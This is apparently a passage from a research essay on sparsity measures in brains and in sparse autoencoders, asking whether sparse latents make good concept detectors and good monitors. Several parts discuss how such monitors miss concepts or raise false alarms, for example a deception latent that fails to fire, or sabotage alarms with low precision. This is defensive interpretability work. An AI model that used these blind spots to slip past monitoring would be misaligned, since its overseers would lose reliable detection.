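Lifetime kurtosis is uninformative here because either kind of score can change while the other stays fixed. If we multiply all of one feature's activations by 1,000, its lifetime kurtosis stays the same, but the feature now dominates every row and makes every row look sparse. Shuffling the entries within each row leaves every population score unchanged, but it can change which inputs each feature fires on. When we randomly shuffle each row of the second matrix, its single always-on feature is replaced by about 63 features that each fire on only one or a few inputs, and the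 other 37 or so never fire.

Dispersal can distinguish codes that are similarly sparse. Willmore, Watters and Tolhurst, in *A comparison of natural-image-based models of simple-cell coding*, compared PCA with Olshausen and Field's sparse coding model, which learns filters that resemble cells in the primary visual cortex (V1). The sparse coding model was only somewhat sparser than PCA, and they needed a measure of dispersal to distinguish the two clearly. The scores also depended on choices largely unrelated to either model. PCA filters that covered a small patch of the image appeared sparser than larger ones, and common ways of preprocessing the images strongly affected both sparseness and dispersal.

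Those results were about models, but a 2011 study used recordings from three areas of the macaque visual cortex (V1, V2 and V4) to examine three common assumptions about real brains.

- **Codes with high lifetime sparseness need few spikes**, the electrical pulses that neurons send. This is false, because lifetime sparseness doesn't depend on the overall firing rate. A neuron that fires ten times as much on every image has the same Treves–Rolls score.
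- **Codes with high lifetime sparseness also have high population sparseness.** The two were not necessarily correlated.
- **The brain maximises lifetime sparseness.** If it did, we might expect the score to rise from V1 to V4, as later areas build on earlier ones, but it did not. This is weaker evidence than the other two results, because each area could already be as sparse as its task allows.

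Responses in all three areas were close to exponentially distributed, like those of feature D in the previous section, which has a Treves–Rolls score of 0.50 and no gap between "off" and "on".

Lehky, Kiani and colleagues recorded from the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Their matrix had 806 photographs as rows and 674 neurons as columns, so they could apply one formula in both directions. An earlier study of the same area, by Franco and co-workers, had concluded that lifetime and population sparseness were equal. The larger sample showed a clear difference. The table gives median scores:

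| Measure | Per neuron | Per image | Per image, after dividing each neuron's responses by its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 |
| Treves–Rolls score | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The last column controls for apparent sparseness caused only by differences in neurons' mean firing rates. Suppose 99 neurons fire at 10 spikes per second for every image, and one fires at 100. Every image then has a population kurtosis of 95 and a Treves–Rolls score of 0.41, although the neurons carry no information about the image. Dividing each neuron's responses by its own mean removes the differences in rate.

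In the real data, the division closes about three quarters of the gap between the per-neuron and per-image scores with the Treves–Rolls measure, but about a fifth with kurtosis. A researcher who used only Treves–Rolls would conclude that unequal average firing rates explain most of the gap, while one who used only kurtosis would conclude that they explain little. Lehky and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in neurons' dynamic range, which is how widely each neuron's responses vary. Neurons with the same mean can have very different ranges, and those with wide ranges produce the extreme values that kurtosis is most sensitive to.

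### Does learning make a code sparser?

If the brain optimises its code for sparseness, the code should become sparser as an animal gains visual experience. Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), first confirmed that a sparse coding model behaves this way when it learns from photographs. They then used 16 electrodes per animal to record neurons in the primary visual cortex of 15 ferrets while each watched movie scenes for a total of 25 minutes. The ferrets ranged in age from 29 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days.

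Sparseness fell with age on all three of the study's measures, with rank correlations of −0.65 for lifetime Treves–Rolls, −0.75 for population Treves–Rolls and −0.79 for the share of electrodes below an activity threshold. Activity on different electrodes also became more interdependent with age, and Berkes and colleagues suggest that this caused the fall in population sparseness.

They also recorded from three adult rats, awake and under four levels of anaesthesia. Anaesthesia interferes with the connections through which neurons in the cortex compete to represent an image, so a code that relies on this competition should become less sparse. But all three measures of sparseness rose as the anaesthesia deepened, so sparseness on its own is poor evidence that a code is working well.

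Each electrode picked up several neurons at once, which lowered the measured sparseness. Berkes and colleagues argue that comparisons between ages remain valid because this affects every recording. That is reasonable as long as the number of neurons per electrode doesn't change much as the animal grows.

Zylberberg and DeWeese replied in 2013, in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, that the ferret data don't rule out sparse coding. Their model, SAILnet, has 250 simulated neurons that inhibit one another. Each neuron adjusts its threshold to keep its average firing rate near a shared target, so the model has a form of dispersal built in. All three of the ferret study's sparseness measures fell during learning when the model started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, but rose when it started with low thresholds and weak inhibition.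 Both versions ended with very similar sparseness and filters like those of V1 cells. Sparseness could also rise or fall in Olshausen and Field's original model, depending on how large its filters were at the start.

The reply shows that the change in a network's sparseness during learning depends on its starting point, so the direction of the change is weak evidence about what the network is optimising. But the starting point can't explain the result in rats, whose sparseness changed in adulthood within a single experiment. That result is still evidence against the idea that the awake cortex actively makes its code sparser.

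### Measuring a thousand neurons at once

Until 2018, researchers mostly estimated population sparseness in monkeys from the lifetime sparseness of neurons recorded one at a time. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured it directly in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*. They showed 2,250 natural images to each of two awake macaques and recorded 1,225 neurons in one and 982 in the other, using a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that neuron's highest response to any image.

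On average, an image strongly activated 0.49% of the neurons in the first monkey and 0.42% in the second, and a neuron responded strongly to 0.49% and 0.41% of the images, respectively. By the identity above, these averages must match apart from rounding, because both equal the number of strong responses in the same matrix divided by its number of entries. Tang and colleagues take the match as a sign that high lifetime sparseness accompanies high population sparseness, but the averages would also match if a few neurons had responded strongly to every image.

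The low level of activity is a real finding, but it depends on the threshold, which is half of each neuron's highest response. Showing a neuron more images tends to raise that maximum, so a smaller share of its responses exceed the threshold. If responses were exponentially distributed, about 9% would count as strong with 100 images but only 1.9% with 2,250. The observed 0.49% is about a quarter of the 1.9%, so these neurons were sparser than an exponential distribution would predict.

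Tang and colleagues also ran a test that could distinguish the three matrices. They trained a decoder to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey was viewing. It was right 54% of the time for the first monkey and 38% for the second, compared with 0.04% for guessing. If the same neurons had responded in the same way to every image, the decoder could have done no better than guessing. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, accuracy was 28% and 21%, about half of what it was with all responses. The decoder needed the strongest 40% of responses in one monkey and 30% in the other to recover almost all of its accuracy. So weaker responses also carry information, which a monitor would lose if it kept only the strongest activations.

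The figures from Tang and colleagues are percentages of images, so a lower number means a sparser neuron. The later paper *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* misreads them as lifetime sparseness scores. It compares "0.49 and 0.41" with its own scores and attributes part of the difference to its larger images. An on/off neuron that fires on 0.49% of images has a Treves–Rolls score of 0.995, on a scale where higher means sparser.

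Not all recordings suggest that visual neurons are extremely sparse. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports recordings from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4. In both areas, the neurons ranged continuously from those that respond to few images to those that respond broadly. Tang and colleagues imaged only a superficial layer of V1, with a different technique, so both results may be right for the cells sampled.

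### Pseudosparseness

The matrix with one always-on feature has a counterpart in the brain, which Lehky and colleagues (2021) call pseudosparseness. Each image strongly activates only a few neurons, but they are largely the same neurons for every image. They measure this by correlating all neurons' responses to one image with their responses to another, then averaging over all pairs of images. The average is near 0 if different images activate unrelated sets of neurons and 1 if the pattern of activity never changes.

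Two simulated populations of 100 neurons, each responding to 10,000 stimuli, illustrate the problem. Every stimulus activates a new random set of neurons in the first population, where the index is 0, and the same set in the second, where the index is 1. Both have the same population kurtosis, 1.705, because kurtosis depends only on how many neurons respond at each strength, not on which neurons respond.

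Lehky and colleagues then reanalysed 15 sets of recordings from seven areas of the macaque cortex and found index values from 0.59 to 0.98. In one monkey, 66 neurons in V1 had an index of 0.78 both for striped patterns and for natural images. The neurons' average responses to the stripes and to the natural images had a correlation of 0.987. Much of what looked like a sparse response to an image was therefore a stable difference in how strongly the neurons responded on average.

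The index is also less sensitive than kurtosis to the number of neurons. With natural images, the index fell from 0.78 for the 66 neurons to 0.73 for samples of ten, while kurtosis went from positive to negative.

A simple decomposition shows what the index measures. Write each activation as $x_{ij} = \mu_j + d_{ij}$, where $\mu_j$ is feature $j$'s average over all inputs and $d_{ij}$ is how far its activation on input $i$ departs from that average. If the departures on different inputs are unrelated, the average correlation between rows is roughly

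$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu) + \operatorname{Var}(d)},$$

where both variances are taken across features. An index of 0.78 therefore means that about 78% of the variance between neurons on a given image comes from differences that would be there on any image. Simulations by Lehky and colleagues fit this account. When they gave all the model neurons the same baseline activity, the index fell from 0.74 to 0.33.

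The index also depends on which inputs are tested. In the same simulations, it fell further when the stimuli covered more of the neurons' tuning range. In the recordings, the lateral intraparietal area, which is involved in spatial processing, had an index of 0.98 for shapes but 0.59 for locations. The anterior inferotemporal cortex showed the opposite pattern, with 0.82 for shapes and 0.94 for locations. Several of these data sets had only eight stimuli, which tends to raise the index. The choice of inputs could also affect how sparse a dictionary's latents appear. A latent for legal language would look permanently active if every test document were a contract, but it could still be an excellent detector on ordinary text.

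Lehky and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists need to reconsider earlier reports of sparse coding. Researchers still use population scores to compare species. *Constrained brain volume in an efficient coding model* found much higher population sparsity in mice than in monkeys or cats watching natural movies. We can't tell from a population score alone whether different scenes activate different neurons.

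Single features can still be useful to a monitor when pseudosparseness is high. In the matrix where each input has its own feature, adding a constant 10 to one feature's activations raises the index from about 0 to 0.99, because that feature now has by far the largest activation on every input. Yet all 100 features still detect their inputs perfectly with suitable thresholds. In transformers, the networks behind most language models, a few dimensions have large values on nearly every input and can distort population scores in the same way.

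Features can be good detectors even when the index is 1. Lehky and colleagues say that perfectly correlated responses carry no information, but this is true only if the responses to different inputs are also equally strong. If every feature doubled its activation on French text and otherwise stayed constant, the pattern across features would never change and the index would be 1, but any one feature would detect French perfectly.

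## Does a low L0 make a feature fire when its concept is present?

Researchers have to choose an L0, directly or through a penalty, for every dictionary they train, so L0 is the sparsity measure with the most evidence about detection. That evidence suggests that lowering L0 makes latents more precise but also more likely to stay silent when their concepts are present. These misses are harder to fix than false alarms, because raising a monitor's threshold can remove weak false alarms, but no threshold can recover a concept when its latent's activation is zero.

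David Chanin wrote or co-wrote most of the relevant studies. They mostly assume that each concept has its own direction and that activations are sums of those directions, or they use synthetic data built that way. Their explanations may not hold for concepts that a model stores differently.

### How a latent goes silent

Absorption can occur when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent concept and "short" is the child. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses two latents to show why training favours a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short". Suppose the concepts are represented by perpendicular unit vectors, $f_1$ for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for "short". Ignoring everything else about the two words, "sun" has the activation vector $f_1$ and "short" has $f_1 + f_2$.

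A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child's latent takes over:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

When $\delta$ is 0, each latent tracks its own concept. On "sun", the parent latent's activation is 1 and the child's is 0 whatever $\delta$ is, and the decoder returns $f_1$. On "short", the activations are

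$$z_1 = (f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_2 = f_2\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1,$$

and the decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$, but the sparsity penalty changes. If a share $p_{10}$ of inputs contains only the parent concept and a share $p_{11}$ contains both, the average sum of the two activations is

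$$p_{10} + (2 - \delta)\,p_{11}.$$

This is lowest when $\delta$ is 1, at which point the parent latent is silent on "short".

In this construction, the child's decoder direction can be longer than one, which the classic SAE loss does not allow. If we hold its length at one, the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1. The penalty on "short" then falls from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1, so the loss still favours absorption, but less strongly.

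Absorption also raises the parent latent's sparsity scores. Suppose 8% of tokens contain only the parent concept and 2% contain both the parent and child concepts. Full absorption lowers the parent latent's firing rate from 10% to 8%. Its Treves–Rolls score rises from 0.90 to 0.92, its Hoyer score from 0.68 to 0.72 and its excess kurtosis from 5.1 to 7.6. Its recall falls from 100% to 80%, yet someone who ranked latents by any of these sparsity measures would prefer it to the latent without absorption.

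The algebra shows that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training leads to it. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained a four-latent SAE on four synthetic concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, each latent matched one concept. When one concept (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent did not fire on any input that contained the child. These inputs made up a fifth of those containing the parent.

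They also let the parent's strength vary. The parent's latent then fired on some of the shared inputs. It reached only about 0.2 when the parent was at its usual strength of 1, and it did not fire when the strength fell to 0.75. A monitor that ignored weak activations would miss both cases.

### The letter S in Gemma-2-2B

A word's first letter is a convenient concept to test in a real language model because the correct label is clear. Chanin and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for it. For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's raw activations, then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

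In one dictionary for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the latent for S had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most S words in a sample prompt but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The second latent's direction overlapped with the probe's about a fifth as much as the S latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting it to zero affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before setting it to zero.

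Across Gemma Scope, letter latents in low-L0 dictionaries tended to have high precision and low recall, and those in high-L0 dictionaries the reverse. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, but no dictionary matched the probes. The best L0 also differed between letters, so Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these averages.

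A token counts as a case of absorption when none of the letter's latents fire, the probe still detects the letter, and one other latent partly aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate rose as L0 fell and as dictionaries got wider. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, each of which can fire in place of a general latent on some inputs.

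The measure probably undercounts absorption. It excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent still fires weakly. It doesn't work beyond layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token. Its cut-offs were chosen by inspecting examples, and it was tested only on spelling. A general latent for deception could likewise fail to fire on one common kind of deception, but we can't infer from the spelling experiments how often that happens.

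More recently, in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) questioned whether these latents tracked letters. They examined 36 dictionaries for the same model and, for each letter, took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of the selected latents closely matched their letter. The latent for B, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests a concept more like "B near the start".

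In one dictionary, the S latent missed 682 tokens starting with S, and a latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them. The "st" latent also fired on the token "estanding", which doesn't start with S. About half the tokens on which absorbing latents like this one fired didn't start with the relevant letter. The specific concept is therefore often not a subset of the general one, even though the general latent still fails to fire where a specific one does.

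Zhang and colleagues also found that as L0 increased, the parent latent became more likely to fire when the child latent did, with the probability rising from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. This supports the claim that a low L0 keeps latents from firing when their concept is present. But they describe the latents at high L0 as representing several unrelated things, so better recall came with worse precision.

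A monitor might recover some of these misses by reading the parent latent's score before the dictionary discards it. Many dictionaries use a TopK rule, which keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. In these dictionaries, the parent latent usually still had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but other latents scored higher. Reading the earlier score wouldn't help in the two-latent construction above, where the encoder cancels the parent's signal.

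### Hedging, and the wrong L0

Absorption happens when each concept has its own latent. If the dictionary is too narrow for that, training can instead mix two correlated concepts into one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and trace it to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

Their simplest example can be solved by hand. Suppose a parent concept occurs on 25% of inputs, and a child concept accompanies it on 5% of inputs and never occurs alone. The dictionary has one latent, whose encoder and decoder share a direction at an angle $\theta$ from the parent's, tilted towards the child's. The amount of squared activation it reconstructs is

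$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

A latent that tracks only the parent has $\theta = 0$ and captures 0.250. The maximum is 0.262, at $\tan\theta = 0.236$, so the best latent for reconstruction contains nearly a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's. *Feature Hedging* also reports a ratio of about a quarter in a trained SAE.

Hedging can cause both false positives and missed detections. If two concepts tend to occur together, a latent for one picks up a little of the other and can fire when only the other is present. If they tend to occur apart, the latent picks up a negative component of the other and fires more weakly when both are present. A stronger sparsity penalty can remove the positive mixing when the correlation is weak, because it penalizes the extra firings. It can't remove the negative mixing, which causes no extra firings.

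In dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell sharply as width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. A very low L0 made hedging somewhat worse in one design, but width had a much larger effect. Making a dictionary narrower to reduce absorption therefore tends to increase hedging.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that a low L0 can cause this mixing even when the dictionary has enough latents for every concept. They generated activations from 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present per input, and trained dictionaries with 50 latents. The latents matched the concepts when the L0 was 11. When it was 5, the dictionary couldn't represent all the concepts present, and every latent mixed in concepts correlated with its own. This mixing reduces the reconstruction error because a latent that includes a little of the concepts that usually appear with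 its own reconstructs part of what the inactive latents would have.

At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. Researchers often compare dictionaries by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would favor the mixed dictionary over the correct one.

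An L0 of 18 was too high and also led to mixed latents, though many were still correct. More latents could fire than there were concepts, and training found degenerate solutions that used the extra latents to blend concepts. Starting with too high an L0 and lowering it to 11 during training recovered the right latents, but starting too low and raising it did not fully recover them.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead measured how much the decoder directions overlap on average, since mixing makes them more alike. In the synthetic data, the overlap was smallest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose steeply below an L0 of about 200, and classifiers built on the latents also did best at roughly that L0. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. However, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 in one Gemma layer,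 so this measure is better for ruling out very low values than for picking the best one.

The figure of 200 seems to contradict the letter experiments, where F1 was highest below 100. Differences in how the tests used latents may partly explain this. The letter experiments treated any nonzero activation of one latent as a firing, so every stray activation lowered F1. The classifiers could combine latents (16 in one set of tests) and learn their own weights and cut-off, which makes weak stray activations much less harmful.

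### The right direction at the wrong times

Synthetic data can separate these two requirements. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Some concepts are much more common than others, many form hierarchies, and an average input contains 34. The recommended dictionaries have only 4,096 latents because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the language model has concepts.

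Raising L0 from 15 to 45 increased recall and reduced precision, as it did in Gemma. The best dictionary reached an F1 of about 0.88. Concepts in this benchmark have linear directions by design, so a missing direction can't explain the remaining errors.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained five dictionary designs at seven L0 values each and used the same data to score them against the ground truth in two ways. The alignment score pairs latents with concepts and measures how closely their directions line up. The F1 score matches each latent to a concept and computes the F1 of its firings. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, F1 fell steadily in four of the designs and peaked at around 25–30 in the fifth, while alignment rose gently or levelled off. A researcher choosing L0 by alignment would therefore tend to pick a higher value than one choosing it by F1.

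This happens because alignment doesn't measure when a latent fires. A latent can point in the right direction and still have a threshold so low that traces of other concepts activate it. The dictionary's limited size helps explain why F1 was best below the true L0 of 34. L0 is the sum of the firing rates, and the 34 includes concepts that don't fit in a dictionary of 4,096 latents, so even a perfect dictionary of that width would have a lower L0.

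For a monitor with a tunable threshold, alignment may matter more than the default F1. Chanin tested this indirectly by training classifiers that each read only one latent and learn their own threshold. Across the 35 dictionaries, their accuracy on concepts within the dictionaries' range had a rank correlation of 0.70 with alignment but only 0.31 with F1. So someone who can tune a threshold on labelled data has some reason to prefer a dictionary with a higher L0, where latents often fire weakly when their concept is absent but less often fail to fire at all when it is present. The experiment went no higher than an L0 of 45, so it doesn't show how far above the true L0 this advice holds.

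### Single latents against probes

Early tests of latents as detectors needed models whose concepts were known. Chanin and colleagues recount that Karvonen and co-workers used models of chess and Othello, where the labels can be read from the board. Other groups had already noticed that latents in language models had poor precision or recall when compared with simple, known proxies for their concepts.

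Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as one on whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE classifiers mostly used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two answers. The paper mainly tested whether adding the SAE classifiers to the available methods would help a researcher who always picked the method with the best validation score.

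The SAE classifiers gave no benefit on average. With plenty of balanced training data, this researcher would choose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly. The SAE classifiers didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either, and they did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. At a given dictionary width, a higher L0 produced better classifiers. But these classifiers combined many latents, so the result doesn't show that any single latent got better.

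A single latent usually does worse than a group. In the Chanin audit, classifiers using one latent from a Gemma-2-2B dictionary averaged 76% accuracy on the same 113 tasks, and those using five averaged 80%. In the synthetic benchmark, which compares latents and probes more cleanly, logistic regression on the raw activations averaged an F1 of 0.974, against 0.88 for the latents of the best dictionary.

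Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE classifiers on eight datasets with shifted data, for example by changing the language of the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The classifiers often generalised worse than logistic regression, even though a latent that tracks a concept should keep working when superficial details change.

Some of the damage came from irrelevant latents. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". The classifier used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved performance on the shifted data by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doing the same on a second task improved performance by 0.052, but a third task needed all eight latents. A single well-chosen latent can therefore be more robust than a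 larger set that happened to fit the training data, though the evidence comes from only three tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found a related trade-off with image data. Latents were mostly inactive on kinds of image absent from the dictionary's training data, but lower activity on these could come with worse detection of familiar kinds. Inactivity on unfamiliar inputs is not enough to show that a latent will remain a good detector when the data change.

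The comparison is a little unfair because a probe needs labelled examples of its concept, while an SAE trains without any. If good labels exist, current evidence favours a probe. A latent is more useful when it reveals a concept that nobody had thought to label. Researchers can then collect examples of the concept and test the latent on them.

### Why rare concepts make precision hard

Most of these tests use far more positive examples than a monitor would see. Suppose a concept appears on 1 in 10,000 inputs, and a latent fires on 90% of the inputs that contain it and on 0.1% of those that don't. Among a million inputs, 100 contain the concept and the latent fires on 90 of them. It also fires on about 1,000 of the remaining 999,900. The share of alarms that are true is

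$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%.$$

On a test set split evenly between the two classes, the same latent would have a precision of 99.9% and an F1 of 0.95. Its error rate within each class would not change, but the test set would have far fewer inputs without the concept for each input with it.

Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more than improving recall:

| Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are true |
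|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

The latent in the first row is already sparse, firing on about 0.11% of inputs, roughly a quarter of the average rate in the earlier example of a dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 64. So a low firing rate, though necessary for detecting a rare concept precisely, is far from sufficient.

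The false-alarm rate also depends on whether each input is a token or a whole transcript. If a latent has a 0.1% false-alarm rate per token and its errors are independent, it will fire at least once in 63% of harmless 1,000-token transcripts. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers that figure, but a threshold that gives few false alarms per token can still flag far too many harmless transcripts.

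An 8% precision may be acceptable if checking an alarm takes little effort. Twelve checks for each real case is reasonable when the concept is sabotage and another model checks the alarms first. But 8% is much too low for a system that acts automatically on every alarm.

### What L0 says about one latent

L0 counts the latents that fire on an input, but it doesn't measure whether they fire when their concepts are present. In the Chanin audit, Chanin gave a dictionary random weights and tuned its threshold until its L0 was about 125, the same as that of a trained Gemma dictionary. Classifiers using five latents averaged 88% accuracy with the trained dictionary and 75% with the random one. Both dictionaries had the same L0, so it can't explain the difference in accuracy.

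The same L0 can suit some latents in a trained dictionary and not others. *Sparse but Wrong* compared Gemma dictionaries with L0s of 200 and 750. At 750, most decoder directions had weaker chance overlaps with the inputs, which suggests less mixing, but a new group of very strong overlaps also appeared. The paper suggests that this L0 may have been too high for some latents and still too low for others. This is plausible because that design applies a single cut-off to every latent, while concepts differ in how often and how strongly they occur.

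L0 is more useful as a guide to which errors to look for. When a dictionary has a low L0, a good first check is to test a latent on specific, common varieties of its concept, because these are the most likely to have latents of their own. When L0 is high, a better first check is to test the latent on inputs that resemble the concept but don't contain it, and to see whether a higher threshold removes the false alarms. Both checks need inputs labelled for the concept, and a latent's recall can be poor on one variety even if its overall F1 is high.

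## Does sparsity predict whether a feature can be described?

On current evidence, sparsity barely predicts whether a feature can be described. A large human study found almost no relation between how often a unit is silent and how well people can tell what activates it. Lowering a dictionary's L0 doesn't reliably give its latents better labels either. Dominance, a feature's share of the total activation on an input, is linked somewhat more clearly to description, but the latents with the largest shares tend to have slightly worse labels. Some of these results depend on how researchers score a description, so this section covers scoring first.

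### How people and language models score descriptions

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understood 767 units from nine vision models. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it most strongly and nine that activated it least. The participant then saw two new images, one from each end of the unit's range, and had to pick the one that belonged with the strong examples. Thirty people judged each unit. With real photographs as examples, people averaged about 80% correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

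Participants in this test did not have to write labels. People can match textures or colours they can't name, so the score measures whether participants can see a pattern, which is slightly different from whether they can describe it.

The usual test for language model features uses written explanations, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reviews its main versions. Bills and co-workers at OpenAI showed GPT-4 five excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and asked it to explain the neuron's behavior. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of new excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. About 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or higher.

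Paulo and co-workers at EleutherAI replaced this method with cheaper questions, such as whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. That cut the estimated cost of scoring 1.5 million features from about $200,000 to $1,300. The cheaper scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the original scores, so the two methods will often disagree about which features have good descriptions.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* adds a method called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). A language model reads the explanation and three passages, one each from the high, middle and low parts of the latent's activation range, and ranks the passages by how strongly it expects each to activate the latent. Only the exact order counts as correct, so guessing is right 17% of the time. The paper compares the methods on 80 invented features, each with one correct explanation and one that swaps the inputs that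 cause high and middling activation. The correct explanation scored higher for all 80 features under DAME, for 67 under a version of the 0-to-10 method, and for at most 22 under methods that test only whether the feature fires.

That last result is expected because both explanations agree about when the feature fires. Whether it matters depends on which activations raise an alert in the monitor. If any nonzero activation does, the label must predict when the feature fires. If only strong activations do, the label must distinguish them from weak ones, and a score based only on whether the feature fires could fail to show that it doesn't.

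### Why a good score can mislead

The nearly random control dictionaries that Korznikov and co-workers trained scored 0.87 on automated description, against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. This is probably because the inputs furthest along almost any direction resemble one another in some way, which gives a language model something to describe. A score of 0.87 is therefore poor evidence that training found a direction the network being studied uses.

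In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped a vision network's activation vectors into clusters. The directions of the clusters scored higher than single neurons on an automatic index of interpretability, but they also scored higher in untrained networks.

A good score also doesn't mean that a feature tracks one concept. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. The label "Socrates or Los Angeles" predicts its firings perfectly, so it gets a perfect score. This label is more useful for monitoring than a wrong one, because a reviewer knows to expect irrelevant alarms about Los Angeles, but the latent is still a poor detector of either concept alone. DAME asks for explanations of at most 15 words to discourage such lists, but the language model's explanations averaged about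 23. Raising the limit to 60 words improved accuracy only from 57% to 60%, so the word limit doesn't seem to be the main problem.

Descriptions can also fit only a feature's highest activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their test on two models, giving people less extreme images to choose between. Accuracy fell sharply even when the images came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and the units people understood best in the easier version weren't necessarily the ones they understood best in the harder one. Monitors like Anthropic's flag everything above the 99th percentile, so a label based on the most extreme examples may not describe many of the inputs just above that threshold. Vision neurons may behave differently from SAE latents, however.

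### Are quieter units easier to understand?

People understood some units much better than others, even within one model, so Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a property that could predict the difference. They reasoned that a rarely active unit probably responds to something specific, which should be easier to spot.

The study used two measures of sparseness. A unit in these networks usually produces a feature map, a grid with one activation for each position in the image. The first measure was the fraction of values in the map that were zero or negative, averaged over a standard set of test images. The second was the fraction of images for which every value in the map was zero or negative. The second measure is one minus the unit's firing rate, if a unit counts as firing on an image when any value in its map is positive.

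Neither measure was strongly related to how well people did. The researchers also checked whether units with a sharply localised response were easier to understand. The rank correlations for local contrast in the feature maps were weak and inconsistent in sign, ranging from −0.24 to 0.14 across models.

I don't think this proves that sparsity is irrelevant. With about 84 units per model, the study could miss a correlation below about 0.2. Each unit's score is also noisy because it is based on thirty responses. If people truly get a unit right 80% of the time, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. But this much noise would probably not hide a strong relationship.

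A more serious limitation is that both measures only count inactive values. They treat a value just below zero the same as a very negative one, whereas the human task takes half of its examples from the most negative end of the range. They also ignore the size of positive activations, which affects Hoyer, Treves–Rolls and kurtosis. Some of those measures could still predict human scores. The responses are public, so someone could check this without recruiting participants.

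### Sparsity over similar images

The usual sparsity measures ignore which inputs activate a feature. A feature that fires only on goldfish is easy to describe, but it can get the same scores as one that fires on goldfish, staircases and wedding cakes, which has no easy description.

Klindt and colleagues used a separate vision network to judge how similar images looked, then placed all the images on a two-dimensional map with similar ones close together. They counted a unit as sparse if the five images that activated it most strongly lay in one small region of the map. Units that were sparser in this sense also scored higher on the researchers' interpretability index.

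The index is the average similarity of a unit's top five images, and the map comes from the same similarity judgments. When those images look alike, the index is high and the images also land close together on the map, so some correlation was built in.

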